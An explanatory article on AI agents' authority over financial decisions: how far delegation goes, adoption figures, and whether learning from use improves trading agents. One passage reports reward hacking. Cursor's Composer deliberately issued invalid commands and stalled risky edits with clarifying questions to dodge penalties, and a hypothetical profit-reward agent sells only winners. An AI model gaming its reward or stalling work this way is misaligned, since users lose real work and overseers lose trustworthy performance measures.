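# How AI systems learn from experience, and why people hand them financial decisions

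## What authority over money do machines have today?

Banks, brokers, fund managers and, more recently, private savers leave some financial decisions to computers. A *financial decision system* is software whose output determines, or helps determine, which asset somebody buys, who gets a loan, or when an order goes to the exchange. Examples include credit-scoring formulas, programs that split a large share order into small ones, and chatbots that savers ask about their pensions. The newest are *AI agents*, which are built on a language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude) and can plan and carry out steps, such as placing an order, through software tools. It matters to the people who own the money whether a system improves with use and how much it may decide without them.

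A system *learns from experience* when the results of its earlier decisions, or data from its use, change how it decides. A program that sells shares whenever they exceed 60% of a portfolio responds to the market every day but doesn't learn, because its rule stays the same. A lender that refits its scoring model each year on past borrowers' repayment records has a system that learns, though slowly and with people doing the refitting. An agent that writes notes on its losing trades and reads them before the next trade may also learn, if the notes change what it does. Replacing a language model with a newer one may well improve a system, but it counts as learning from experience only if records of the old model's use went into making the new one.

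Some models keep updating after their release instead of waiting for a scheduled retraining, a method called continual learning. Mills (2026) writes in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), that these models could respond sooner to fraud patterns and markets, which shift faster than periodic updates, but are harder to test and audit. A model may also change substantially after someone has granted it authority.

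### Formal and real authority

Take a client with a human financial adviser. By contract the adviser recommends and the client decides. Every month the adviser sends a list of trades with a signature line at the bottom, and every month the client signs it unread. *Formal authority*, the recognised right to make the final decision, has not moved, since the client could still refuse any trade on the list. *Real authority*, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right, passed to the adviser when the client stopped reading. The paperwork looks the same before and after. (The pair of terms comes from a model of organisations that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997.)

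The example also applies when the adviser is software. The client who signs without reading is showing *deference*, which means accepting a machine's decision without independently judging its merits. Deferring on one trade matters little and is often sensible, but a client who defers habitually gives the software control of the portfolio.

Formal authority is easier to observe than real authority. Brokers publish permissions, account limits and approval requirements, and pollsters can ask about them. Real authority depends on what people do when asked for approval, which is much harder to observe. An agent with a narrow mandate may in practice run the whole account if its owner approves everything. An owner who has granted sweeping permissions may also check every position each evening and override freely, so the machine controls less than its settings suggest.

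### Five degrees of authority

On the formal side, five degrees cover most of what people have arranged so far:

1. The machine informs.
2. The machine recommends.
3. The machine acts after approval.
4. The machine acts alone within limits.
5. The machine chooses its own strategy.

A chatbot informs when a saver pastes in the terms of an account and asks for a summary, and it recommends when the saver asks which account to open. The distinction is less clear than it looks, because a summary that mentions only three funds out of three thousand has already greatly narrowed the saver's choice.

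At the third degree, the software prepares the transaction and waits for approval. Ivy, an assistant from the startup Podium Markets AI, analyses a customer's portfolios at several brokers and proposes investments that fit the customer's savings goals and risk profile. The customer must still approve every purchase and sale, according to Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, a Swedish article that relays reporting by CNBC. The article also relays an expectation that private investors who now trade a couple of times a month might make many trades a day through an agent. That could weaken the approval step, because someone who can properly consider two trades a month is likely to approve forty a day almost without reading them.

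The fourth degree predates the current excitement about AI. Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront ask a new customer about goals and tolerance for risk and assign a mix of index funds. Once the customer approves the plan, the software rebalances the account for years without asking again. Execution algorithms do something similar for professionals. When a pension fund's trader decides to sell a million shares, a program spreads the sale over the day in hundreds of small orders to avoid pushing the price down, choosing the timing and size of each one. Both systems act without asking permission, but neither has much discretion. A robo-adviser can't decide to move the customer's money into copper futures, and the execution program can't decide to keep the shares.

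Only at the fifth degree does the machine choose the plan itself, after a person supplies a goal and a sum of money. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, Ruppert lists the kinds of agent that member firms are beginning to explore. Ruppert describes one kind, "trade execution agents", as analysing market conditions, generating trading strategies and executing the transactions, with varying levels of human oversight. This is much more authority than splitting up an order that somebody else has decided on. Ruppert does not give the number of firms involved or the amount of money that such agents handle.

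Mills uses a similar scale, taken from earlier academic work on levels of autonomy, but he orders it by the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. His observer watches a system that acts continuously within boundaries set in advance. That matches the fourth degree, and his scale stops there. The extra step seems worth having because a customer can limit the money without limiting the method, for example by capping an account at $1,000 and leaving open everything about how the machine invests it.

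### The brokerage agents of 2026

Retail brokers launched products of this kind in 2026. Robinhood (2026), the US trading app, announced on 27 May that customers could open a dedicated account for an agent, separate from the rest of their portfolio, and connect an agent of their choice. The agent can reach only the money in that account. Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that the agent can trade without the customer's approval of each transaction, although Quartz (2026) reports that agents will show customers a preview of certain orders first. Robinhood's support staff can look up what a customer told an agent and what the agent then did, which helps to settle complaints. But the company does not supervise or audit the outside agents and leaves the monitoring to customers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And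 AI Credit Card*.

The agent's degree of authority depends on the customer's instructions. Fortune (2026) gives the examples of rebalancing a portfolio in response to certain events and buying a stock at a given price. An agent with instructions like these acts alone within limits, and the second instruction is little more than a limit order. But a customer can also tell the agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch, an example in Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The agent then picks the assets and their weights, which make up most of a strategy. The account, the permissions and the cap are the same in both cases, so a count of customers with agent accounts would not distinguish those who delegate specific trades from those who delegate all their investment decisions.

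By March, before Robinhood, eToro was letting investors delegate trades to their own agents inside sub-accounts with a fixed budget, according to Chmiel (2026) in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. He cites an FM Intelligence analysis that found at least ten brokers and platform vendors connecting agents to live client accounts in the first half of the year. The crypto exchange Bybit keeps the agent's activity separate from the customer's main balance. ThinkMarkets' own agent can place trades but cannot touch client funds. Moomoo's tool turns plain-English instructions into orders across five markets, though the person giving the instructions may still make every decision.

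Hannah Erin Lang of the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, adds Webull and Public to the list and describes some of the customers. Colin Edsman, a hairdresser and stay-at-home father, runs several Claude agents on a separate Robinhood account. One scans the market for promising stocks and funds, another checks the open positions before the close, and a third writes a weekly performance report. Dean Ahrens, who is 19, has an agent at Public that searches data on options trades for large, aggressive bets, scores them, checks the best one against a list of criteria and buys. Ahrens wrote the rules the agent applies, so his arrangement belongs at the fourth degree. Edsman's is probably nearer the fifth, since finding investments is part of his agents' job.

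Several of these products use separate accounts and fixed budgets, which keep the customer's other savings out of the agent's reach. These limits do not make the agent's choices match the customer's intentions. As Realtid points out, a phrase like "high risk" or "aggressive growth" can be read in several ways, and an agent may act on one the customer did not intend.

### How many firms and households

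Three figures appear in accounts of how much authority over money machines have today: 52% of financial firms, 20% of British adults and 20% of one broker's trading volume. They measure different things, and none measures the *delegation level*, the share of decisions of a given kind that people leave to the machine.

The 52% figure for firms reached the press in June 2026 through the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the stability of the financial system. The FSB defines agentic AI strictly, as autonomous systems that plan, reason and execute complex high-level goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). By that definition, 52% would be strikingly high. But the figure is not the FSB's own, as Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* makes clear.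 It comes from a survey in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, researchers questioned 352 financial firms, of which 203 were fintechs (young, technology-led companies) and 149 were traditional institutions.

The 52% is made up of 29% of firms that were still piloting agents and 23% that had gone further and were "scaling" or "transforming". The share was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and 37% of them had fewer than 50 employees. The Cambridge researchers warn that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. They also cite a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Nvidia has a commercial interest in AI, so its survey is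 not much of an independent check, but its result is close to the 23%. Something over a fifth is probably a better estimate than 52% for firms with agents in real use. Even that may be too high, because Mills complains that vendors now attach the word "agentic" to older rule-based workflows with little autonomy.

A firm can also use agents heavily without giving them any authority over money. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance separately reports how firms use AI of every kind, including in pilots. Process automation is the most common use, at 79%, followed by customer support at 74%. Only 40% of fintechs and 42% of traditional institutions use AI for trading and portfolio work, and 34% and 37% use it for professional financial advice. Much of the trading figure may come from software that reads research for a human trader. Reuters reports that firms already use agents in fraud detection,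 customer service and back-office work, and Mills judges that most deployments remain limited in scope and under human oversight. The large adoption figure for firms therefore mainly reflects the first three degrees, and tasks at some distance from the investment decision.

When the FCA published the Mills Review in July 2026, it said that a fifth of people, or 11 million UK adults, were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. The figure comes from Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), an online survey conducted in April 2026 of 5,026 people with a day-to-day bank account, a group that covers nearly all UK adults. The pollsters described three versions of a financial assistant and asked how likely people would be to use each one if it were available now. Of those surveyed, 36% said they definitely or probably would use an assistant that reviews accounts and makes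 recommendations, 30% said so of one that can act but asks permission each time, and 20% of one that acts by itself on pre-set instructions or goals.

These are stated intentions about a product that most of the respondents had never seen. The same survey's figures on behaviour are much smaller. Among people who do any personal finance task (92% of the sample), 16% used AI for at least one such task. Of those users, 72% had it summarise or explain information, 61% had it suggest what to do, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That 14% is about 108 people, or roughly 2% of everyone in the survey. It could include people whose budgeting tool only reads their transactions, so the share who have given AI authority over their money is below 2%, compared with the 20% who liked the idea.

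Users in the Yonder/FCA survey did not seem to defer much to AI either. Among people who had used AI when shopping for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources. Between 14% and 25% said they followed its suggestion. These groups were small and people could give more than one answer, but the pattern holds from current accounts to investments. In April 2026 most British users of AI for money matters were at the first two degrees.

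The other 20% figure is a forecast. Neil McDonald, the US chief executive of Moomoo, estimated that agents could execute about 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to the same Hindustan Times article. Moomoo had introduced agentic trading in April, and McDonald has a product to promote. Even if the forecast comes true, trading volume is a poor guide to how many customers have delegated anything, since an agent that trades all day can outweigh many people who buy a fund once a month. Volume also doesn't measure autonomy, because it includes both orders that customers dictated word for word and orders that agents came up with themselves.

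### The claim, as a chain

On these figures machines hold a good deal of narrow authority over money and, as far as anyone has measured, very little of the broad kind. The interesting claim is about what happens next. It says that authority will grow out of the machines' own performance, in four links:

1. Use improves the system.
2. Better results win trust.
3. Trust transfers authority.
4. Authority brings more use.

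The fourth link leads back to the first, so if all of them hold, the process reinforces itself. A machine would come to run a person's finances through a series of small, individually reasonable extensions of its authority, without anyone needing to decide that it should.

Evidence for parts of the chain is easy to find. Ahrens told the Journal that his account at Public had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, and that he was thinking about how to bring the agent into his overall portfolio. His story includes the second and third links, good results and a willingness to give the agent more money. Nothing in it suggests the first, that the agent got better with practice. The agent may have had a good strategy from the start, or just a good few months. In the British survey, 20% of all adults were willing to use the autonomous assistant, compared with 28% of those who already use AI.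 Using AI may build trust, or people who trust machines may start using them sooner, which would produce the same numbers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 39% of the firms that credited AI with higher profits had deployed agents, against 18% of those that saw no change in profit. Agents may have raised the profits, or profitable firms may have had the money to deploy agents, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which.

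Each link can fail. When a customer connects a language model to a brokerage account, the broker records the results of the trades, but the model doesn't learn from them unless somebody trains it on them or the agent keeps usable notes. Good results may be luck, and they may not persuade people. In the Yonder/FCA survey, 24% of people said that nothing would get them to use AI in financial services. Trust can grow for years without anyone raising the cap on the account, and authority can shift without trust, as it does when a busy client stops reading. Wide authority also doesn't guarantee much activity. A machine with full control of a retirement account that it keeps in index funds for twenty years makes very few decisions, so it produces little experience to learn from.

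## How does a decision system improve through use?

The first link in the chain, that use improves the system, is an economic idea much older than AI. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the labour that went into each aeroplane against the plane's place in the production sequence. The hours fell steeply at first and then more slowly, and on logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, gives the relation as

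labour hours for the Nth airframe = b × N^(−1/3)

where b is the labour for the first one. Doubling N multiplies the hours by 2^(−1/3), about 0.79, so each doubling saves roughly a fifth. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours, the 8th takes 50,000, the 64th takes 25,000 and the 1,000th takes 10,000. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, calls this an 80% curve: the eighth plane needs 80% of the fourth's labour, and the hundredth 80% of the fiftieth's. The percentage saved per doubling stays the same, but each doubling takes twice as many planes as the last.

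Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* examines Boeing's production of the B-17 bomber. The five planes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and by August 1944 the figure was 15,316. In a simple fit of Wright's formula, labour per plane falls by 27.9% each time cumulative output doubles. But monthly output also rose, from five planes to a peak of 362, and large-scale production saves labour even without learning. The two causes are hard to separate because total output and the rate of output usually rise together. In one of Mishina's fuller regressions, which includes monthly output, the effect of cumulative output is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright himself was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The same problem arises with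 software. A trading app may improve during a year in which it gains a million users, but if its developer also installed a newer language model that year, the users' data may have contributed nothing.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on Wright's finding and called it *learning by doing*. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems and that repetition alone teaches little. On that view, a program would learn little from carrying out ten thousand nearly identical portfolio rebalancings.

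### When the learner is software

A human trader's experience stays largely in the trader's head, but a factory keeps some experience outside its workers' heads. NBER's *Learning by Doing* summarises a study of a car plant where the average defect rate halved with each tenfold rise in cumulative output. When the plant added a second shift, that shift's average defect rate began below the first shift's, so some of the know-how evidently belonged to the equipment and the organisation.

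Nearly everything a software system has learned is stored in files, and copying a file costs almost nothing. A bank can refit its fraud model on last month's cases and run the new version in every branch by the evening, but if the refit went wrong, every branch gets the error too. Copying a system also multiplies its decisions faster than its experience. If a thousand copies of an agent all buy the same share on the same morning, they learn little more than one copy would.

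Stored files also preserve knowledge that people lose over time. The aircraft production data in *Learning and Forgetting* fit a model in which a firm's experience depreciates over time and only some of it carries over to the next generation of aircraft. A stored AI model doesn't lose what it has learned this way, but the market can come to differ from the data it was trained on. Replacing it with a newer model can also discard what it had learned, much as a firm loses some of its experience when it switches to a new aircraft design.

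Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, identify three ways that learning from customer data differs from the factory learning T. P. Wright studied. Learning from customer data makes a product more valuable to customers rather than cheaper to make. A firm can tailor the improvement to a single customer, and the product can improve while the customer is still using it. The results of using a decision system can change its later decisions in four main ways.

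### Refitting a statistical model

The oldest way to improve a decision system is to update a statistical model with new outcomes. In the simplest case, the model is one number, such as a default rate. A lender that has seen 5 defaults in 100 loans, and then sees 8 in the next 100, raises its estimate from 5% to 6.5%. Updating a full credit-scoring model adjusts the weights on many characteristics at once, such as income, existing debt and missed payments.

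Updating the model may take minutes, but the outcomes it learns from can take years to arrive, because a borrower who is up to date on payments after six months may still default in the second year. Inspecting the update is comparatively easy if the model is a short formula, because the lender's risk staff, or an outside auditor with access, can compare last year's weights with this year's and ask why income now counts for less. If the model consists of a thousand decision trees, the reviewers mostly have to run the old and new versions on the same applicants and see whose decisions change.

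### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no list of correct answers. The system takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, and training then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In a basic version the program keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

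The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. Suppose a program that sells shares for a pension fund estimates that waiting a minute saves $2 per order. It waits and saves $7. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to $2.50. A larger α would make the estimate adapt faster but also make it more sensitive to luck.

In a language model, the same principle adjusts billions of internal numbers, the *weights*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from outside finance, in which the code-editor company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if it passes. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the measure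 of how often Composer's edits stayed in the code improved by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains, which the company itself reported, are modest for a process that uses billions of tokens (fragments of text) per cycle. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that progress shows only with large batches.

A flawed reward can also teach a system the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these cases never earned a bad score. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when a task looked likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The engineers noticed this second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Similarly, a financial agent whose reward counts realised profits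 but ignores paper losses can improve its score by selling only investments that have gained value.

Nobody can identify such a change by inspecting the model's weights. The developer can test the new model's behaviour, but outsiders can do so only as far as the developer allows.

### Written lessons

An agent can also learn without any change to its language model. After a trade, the agent writes a note on what happened. Software stores the note and adds it to the model's input before a similar decision. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes several versions. FinMem keeps market events and trading outcomes in a layered memory and adjusts its stance on risk as conditions change. FinAgent compares its earlier trades with the price movements that followed and recommends corrections. FinCon turns changes in profit and loss into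 written investment beliefs and passes them to the component agents that need to revise their approach.

A new note can affect the next decision, and if the product gives access, the agent's owner can read, correct or delete it. This is the only one of the four routes where an ordinary customer could plausibly check the change. Checking gets harder when the agent edits more than its notes. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that carry their own updates into later decisions from a smaller group that change their own strategy code or even the procedure by which they update themselves, and deleting a note will not undo those changes.

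A readable note can still be wrong. Suppose an agent buys an airline's shares the day before its results, the shares fall 4%, and the agent writes that it should avoid airlines before results. Perhaps the shares fell because the oil price jumped that morning. Judging a rule, a memory or a manager by the result that followed its use is called *outcome credit*, and a single trade is very weak evidence for such a judgment. Hua and colleagues point out that memory and reflection make an agent's changes easier to trace, but noisy returns can hide which decision caused a gain or loss. The presence of a note also doesn't prove that it affected the model's decision. To find out, the owner would have to rerun the decision without the note and compare.

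### Retraining by the developer

The company behind a model can also train its next version on data from many users, such as their corrections and the suggestions they accepted or refused. Cursor's Composer model combines this with reinforcement learning. Cursor describes its frequent updates as unusual and says that most other providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months.

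Customers can inspect little of how a model was improved beyond the new version itself and whatever documentation the developer publishes. A model that is better on average may also be worse at their particular task. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams that run agents for real users and found that instructions and tests built around one model's behavior can stop working with a newer model. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones. Confidentiality can also prevent providers from using customers' data to improve a model. One team that handles medical records has a contract that bars the model provider from training on its users' data.

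### Which routes do deployed systems use?

Most teams that deploy AI systems use off-the-shelf models and leave the learning to people. Of the 20 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth between April and November 2025, 14 used a model without training its weights further. Five used fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, three of them only for some clients. One, in scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said they avoided extra training because it takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it whenever the provider changed the underlying model.

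The same researchers also surveyed a larger group of deployed agents. People wrote 79% of those agents' instructions, either by hand or with a language model's help, and automatic optimisers accounted for 9%. Teams commonly improve a system by collecting user interactions, having experts review them and building a set of test questions. This can count as learning from experience, but the system improves only as fast as the engineers work, and they choose what it learns.

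Finance was one of the leading fields in the survey, accounting for 44% of the systems whose field was given. But the 20 detailed cases span several sectors, and some came from the researchers' own networks. The interviews are also about a year old, so more teams may now train on live feedback. Three of the 20 teams already planned to use reinforcement learning.

In the research literature, by contrast, 15 of the 20 trading systems that Hua and colleagues compare use memory, reflection or both, and three turn results into a reward. Most are prototypes, and whether their notes improve their trading needs separate testing. On this evidence, the common arrangement in 2026 is fairly conservative. Lenders refit statistical models on repayment records, engineers edit the instructions of language-model agents, some trading agents keep notes, and developers occasionally replace the underlying models.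 None of these studies documents a financial agent in public use that retrains itself on its own profits every few hours, the way Composer's developers retrain it on code edits.

### What a lender can and cannot learn

Lending shows how slowly even a clean signal accumulates. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of borrower default. The lender doesn't know this and estimates the rate from the share of its own loans that went bad. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate, is

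√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true default rate and n the number of loans. With p = 0.05 and 100 loans it comes to about 2.2 percentage points, and with 10,000 loans to 0.22. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. After 100 loans the lender could reasonably believe anything from about 1% to 9%, which covers both an excellent business and a poor one. After 10,000 the range is roughly 4.6% to 5.4%, and further loans of the same kind will seldom change a decision. (The error follows a curve like Wright's with an exponent of −1/2, so each doubling cuts it by 29%.)

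The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession they don't. If defaults within a year have a correlation of only 1%, the standard error after 10,000 loans made in that year is still about 2.2 points, the same as for 100 independent loans. To reduce the error, the lender needs data from more years, which neither computing power nor copying can provide.

The lender also learns nothing about the people it turns away by collecting more of its usual data. Suppose it earns $80 on a $1,000 loan that is repaid and loses $600 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default rate of about 11.8%. Based on old and unreliable figures, it believes 15% of a certain group would default, so it expects to lose $22 per loan and refuses them all. If the true rate is 5%, each loan would have earned $46 on average. The lender never finds out, because a refused applicant has no repayment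 record with it. Refitting the model every year doesn't change the belief, and the model may look excellent when tested on the borrowers the lender approved.

A lender that is too generous to a group will see the defaults and correct itself, but it won't notice when it is too strict, because its own records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Records of how those applicants repaid other lenders can help, if other lenders accepted them.

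Otherwise the remedy is *exploration*, which means making some decisions in order to learn from them, even though they look worse than the alternative. The opposite is *exploitation*, acting on the best current estimate. Our lender could approve 200 applicants from the group at random. If the 15% belief is right, the trial loses an expected $4,400. If the true rate is 5%, the trial earns about $9,200, and lending to 2,000 such applicants the next year earns another $92,000. On those numbers, the trial is worth running even if the lender sees only a 5% chance that it has misjudged the group.

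The lender has to choose the 200 applicants at random, because approving only the safest-looking ones would reveal little about the rest. Even a random sample of 200 loans can mislead. If a group's true default rate is 15%, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the sample's rate will fall below break-even. The lender would then expand into a losing business, but it would see the losses and could stop. The test also harms people outside the firm, since some borrowers will default on loans that the lender would normally have refused. A client who gives a machine a trial period is exploring in the same sense.

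Missing outcomes are mostly not a problem in trading listed shares. An agent that decides not to buy a share can look up the price a week later and estimate what it would have earned. The exception is an order big enough to move the market, because its effect can only be observed by placing it.

### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

When a lender pools data from its borrowers, one person's default changes the terms for the next applicant. Hagiu and Wright call this *across-user learning*. Their example is Google Maps, which uses every driver's movements to improve its traffic forecasts. In *within-user learning*, what the product learns from a customer benefits only that customer. Google's Nest thermostat, for example, learns when a household likes the heating on. Financial software can do both. A fraud model learns mostly across users, while an assistant that keeps notes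 on a client's tax position, dislikes and spending habits uses within-user learning.

In a model of two competing firms, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any learning and f(N) is the value added by experience, up to a ceiling. With across-user learning, N counts all the customers the firm has served. With within-user learning, N counts only how often the firm has served this one customer, so a customer who switches firms gives up the value added by their own past use.

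An assistant might be worth $100 a year to a new client, with each year of use adding $30 to its annual value, up to a maximum of $220 after four years. An equally good rival would also start at $100 and improve at the same rate. A client who switches after one year is $30 worse off in the first year than if they had stayed, and $120 worse off in total by the time the rival catches up. After four years, the first-year loss is $120 and the total is $300. Even a rival with a million other clients starts with no knowledge of this one. Leaving therefore becomes more expensive as the product improves, even without an exit fee.

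When systems learn only across users, a customer can leave without this loss, because the rival's pooled knowledge is available to newcomers from the first day. In the model, the winning firm earns more, all else equal, when it learns across users, although within-user learning holds on to customers better. Customers who expect switching to get harder would benefit later from a strong rival, so the winning firm has to offer a better price to attract them. But customers in the model have complete information and foresight. A saver who signs up for a free assistant has probably not worked out what they would lose by leaving in four years, and may not get that discount.

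When both kinds of learning operate together, customers also have a reason to choose the firm they expect others to choose, because its shared model should improve the most and they will find it hard to leave later. But Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, warn against exaggerating the advantage of having more data. The benefit often runs out after relatively few customers. The lender with 10,000 loans was already close to that point, at least for its average borrower. Competitors can also buy data or build better algorithms. In speech recognition, public datasets and better AI have largely removed the value of a firm's recordings of its own users.

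### When use teaches something

Learning from use works best when decisions are frequent, feedback is quick and clear, and the environment stays much the same. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and users almost immediately accept or reject each suggestion it displays. Composer gets its feedback within an hour. By contrast, a pension fund that revises its asset mix every quarter makes 40 of these decisions in ten years.

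Feedback that arrives quickly can be less informative. Jackson and colleagues expect that as their model takes on longer tasks, users will respond less often but more informatively, because they will be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. In finance, feedback is often slow, unclear, or both. Pan and colleagues report that an insurance agent's mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals, whereas programmers can run a test suite in minutes. A loan default is fairly clear feedback, but it arrives slowly. A share price is available every second but is weak evidence of whether buying was a good decision. If a trading rule earns an average of 0.05% per trade, with a standard deviation of 1%, it takes 400 independent trades before the average gain is as large as its standard error.

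Among financial tasks, splitting up a large order probably suits learning best, because the program receives the price of each small order within moments. Fraud detection also offers plenty of cases, but fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working. A mortgage lending model is tested only in a downturn, and by then its data describe a different period. An agent that picks shares can trade as often as its owner likes and always has prices to learn from, but, as in fraud detection, the patterns it learns may not last, because other traders may find and exploit them too.

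## Do trading systems get better by learning from their own trades?

Trading agents that learn from their own results change how they trade, but in recent tests this has not reliably made them earn more. Researchers often compare such an agent with the *equal-weight portfolio*, also called 1/N, which puts the same sum in each of N assets. It needs no forecast, yet it is hard to beat. A learning agent should also beat a copy of itself with the learning switched off, because otherwise its profits may come from the underlying language model or a rising market.

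### What one trade can show

Suppose an agent divides up a portfolio once a month and reads a stored lesson before each decision. In March the lesson is to buy more after a strong week, and the portfolio gains 4.1%, when it would have gained 4.3% without the lesson. In April the lesson is to hold more cash when prices swing widely, and the portfolio loses 2.9%, when it would have lost 3.4% without the lesson. The March lesson therefore lowered the return by 0.2 percentage points, while the April lesson raised it by 0.5. An agent that relies on outcome credit, judging each lesson by the gain or loss that followed, will still rank the March lesson higher, because the market rose in March and fell in April.

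More decisions in March would not have helped the agent much, since the same market move would have affected all of them. A chess program can replay an opening a thousand times to see which reply wins most often, but the agent can trade through that March only once. It can wait for more months, but conditions may change in the meantime, and an agent that has learned to hold cash in a falling market can miss gains when the market recovers.

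Wu, Cai and Wang (2026), in *MemTrial*, measured how far this distorts what trading agents learn. They had a language model write several drafts of the same portfolio decision, some with a given lesson in the prompt and some without. They then calculated what every draft would have earned at the actual prices. A lesson's *contribution* is the average result of the drafts that used it minus the average result of those that didn't. Its outcome credit is just the first of those averages. Because each lesson appears in half the drafts,

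outcome credit = average result of all drafts + ½ × contribution

For the March lesson, this is 4.2% − 0.1% = 4.1%. The market accounts for nearly all of it.

On real prices, a lesson's outcome credit had a rank correlation of +0.91 to +0.97 with the equal-weight portfolio's result, depending on the benchmark. Its correlation with the lesson's own contribution was −0.03 to +0.11. An agent that accumulates outcome credit therefore records which lessons it was reading when the market went up.

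### How the earlier learning agents did

Wu and colleagues tested four existing methods of learning from experience, FinMem, MemRL, Reflexion and ExpeL, on three benchmarks. PortBench has 99 assets and monthly decisions, InvestorBench has four stocks and daily decisions, and ClassAlloc has five asset classes and monthly decisions. They ran PortBench twice, once showing the agent the prices of all eligible assets and once showing only eight. The scores below are returns after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk.

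| Benchmark | Equal weight | Same model, no memory | Best earlier learning agent | MemTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, all prices (% a month) | 2.02 | 1.60 | 1.63 | 1.98 |
| PortBench, eight prices (% a month) | 2.02 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.01 |
| InvestorBench (hundredths of 1% a day) | 10.45 | 8.43 | 8.93 | 10.40 |
| ClassAlloc (% a month) | 0.623 | 0.657 | 0.633 | 0.613 |

On PortBench and InvestorBench, the best earlier learning agent ended 15% to 38% below equal weight. Memory doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the same model without memory ended 19% to 47% below. The best learner did slightly better than the model without memory in all three of these rows, but it was chosen from four after the results were known, which makes learning look more helpful than it was. In the first row, the other three learners did worse than the model without memory. On ClassAlloc, the model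 without memory beat both equal weight and all four learners.

The PortBench comparison has two weaknesses. It barely tests continued learning, because the memory modules of FinMem and MemRL received no feedback after July 2019, years before the test months of 2023 and 2024. Also, when the agents could see all the prices, equal weight's lead over every other method depended on a single month, November 2024, when cryptocurrencies rose by 129%. InvestorBench has neither problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the InvestorBench test with seven other language models and at several settings, and no earlier language-model method beat equal weight in any of the eleven configurations. None of these models was among the strongest available by October 2026, so stronger models may do better.

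### MemTrial's remedy

MemTrial, the agent that Wu and colleagues propose, uses the drafts to decide which lessons to follow. At each decision, it retrieves the four stored lessons most relevant to current conditions. Of the 16 possible combinations of these lessons, it writes a draft for each of the eight that contain an even number: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each lesson therefore appears in four drafts and is absent from the other four. All eight drafts apply to the same market, so the shared move cancels out when MemTrial subtracts the average result of the drafts without a lesson from the average result of those with it.

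A contribution measured on one date is still mostly noise, so MemTrial pools the measurements across dates and across lessons with similar content. It then predicts how the next four lessons will rank and checks the prediction once the results are known. It acts on its predictions only after at least ten checks, and only if the predictions have beaten chance at the 5% significance level. Until then, it holds a blend that starts close to 90% equal weight and gradually shifts towards the mixture that has worked best.

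MemTrial finished within 2.2% of equal weight on PortBench and InvestorBench, mostly because it held something close to the equal-weight portfolio. Its predictions passed the test on at most 0.6% of decisions there. When Wu and colleagues gave the other language-model agents the same anchor, those agents finished within 1% of MemTrial. On ClassAlloc, the predictions passed on about 15% of decisions, but the drafts MemTrial then used earned 0.05 percentage points a month less than the blend would have. With a standard error of 0.07, that difference was not detectable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that gains from memory on real markets "remain to be shown".

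The InvestorBench results suggest why. The lessons made a detectable difference to the result on about 85% of days, so the agent was certainly using them. But how much a lesson contributed on past days did not predict how much it contributed on the days that followed.

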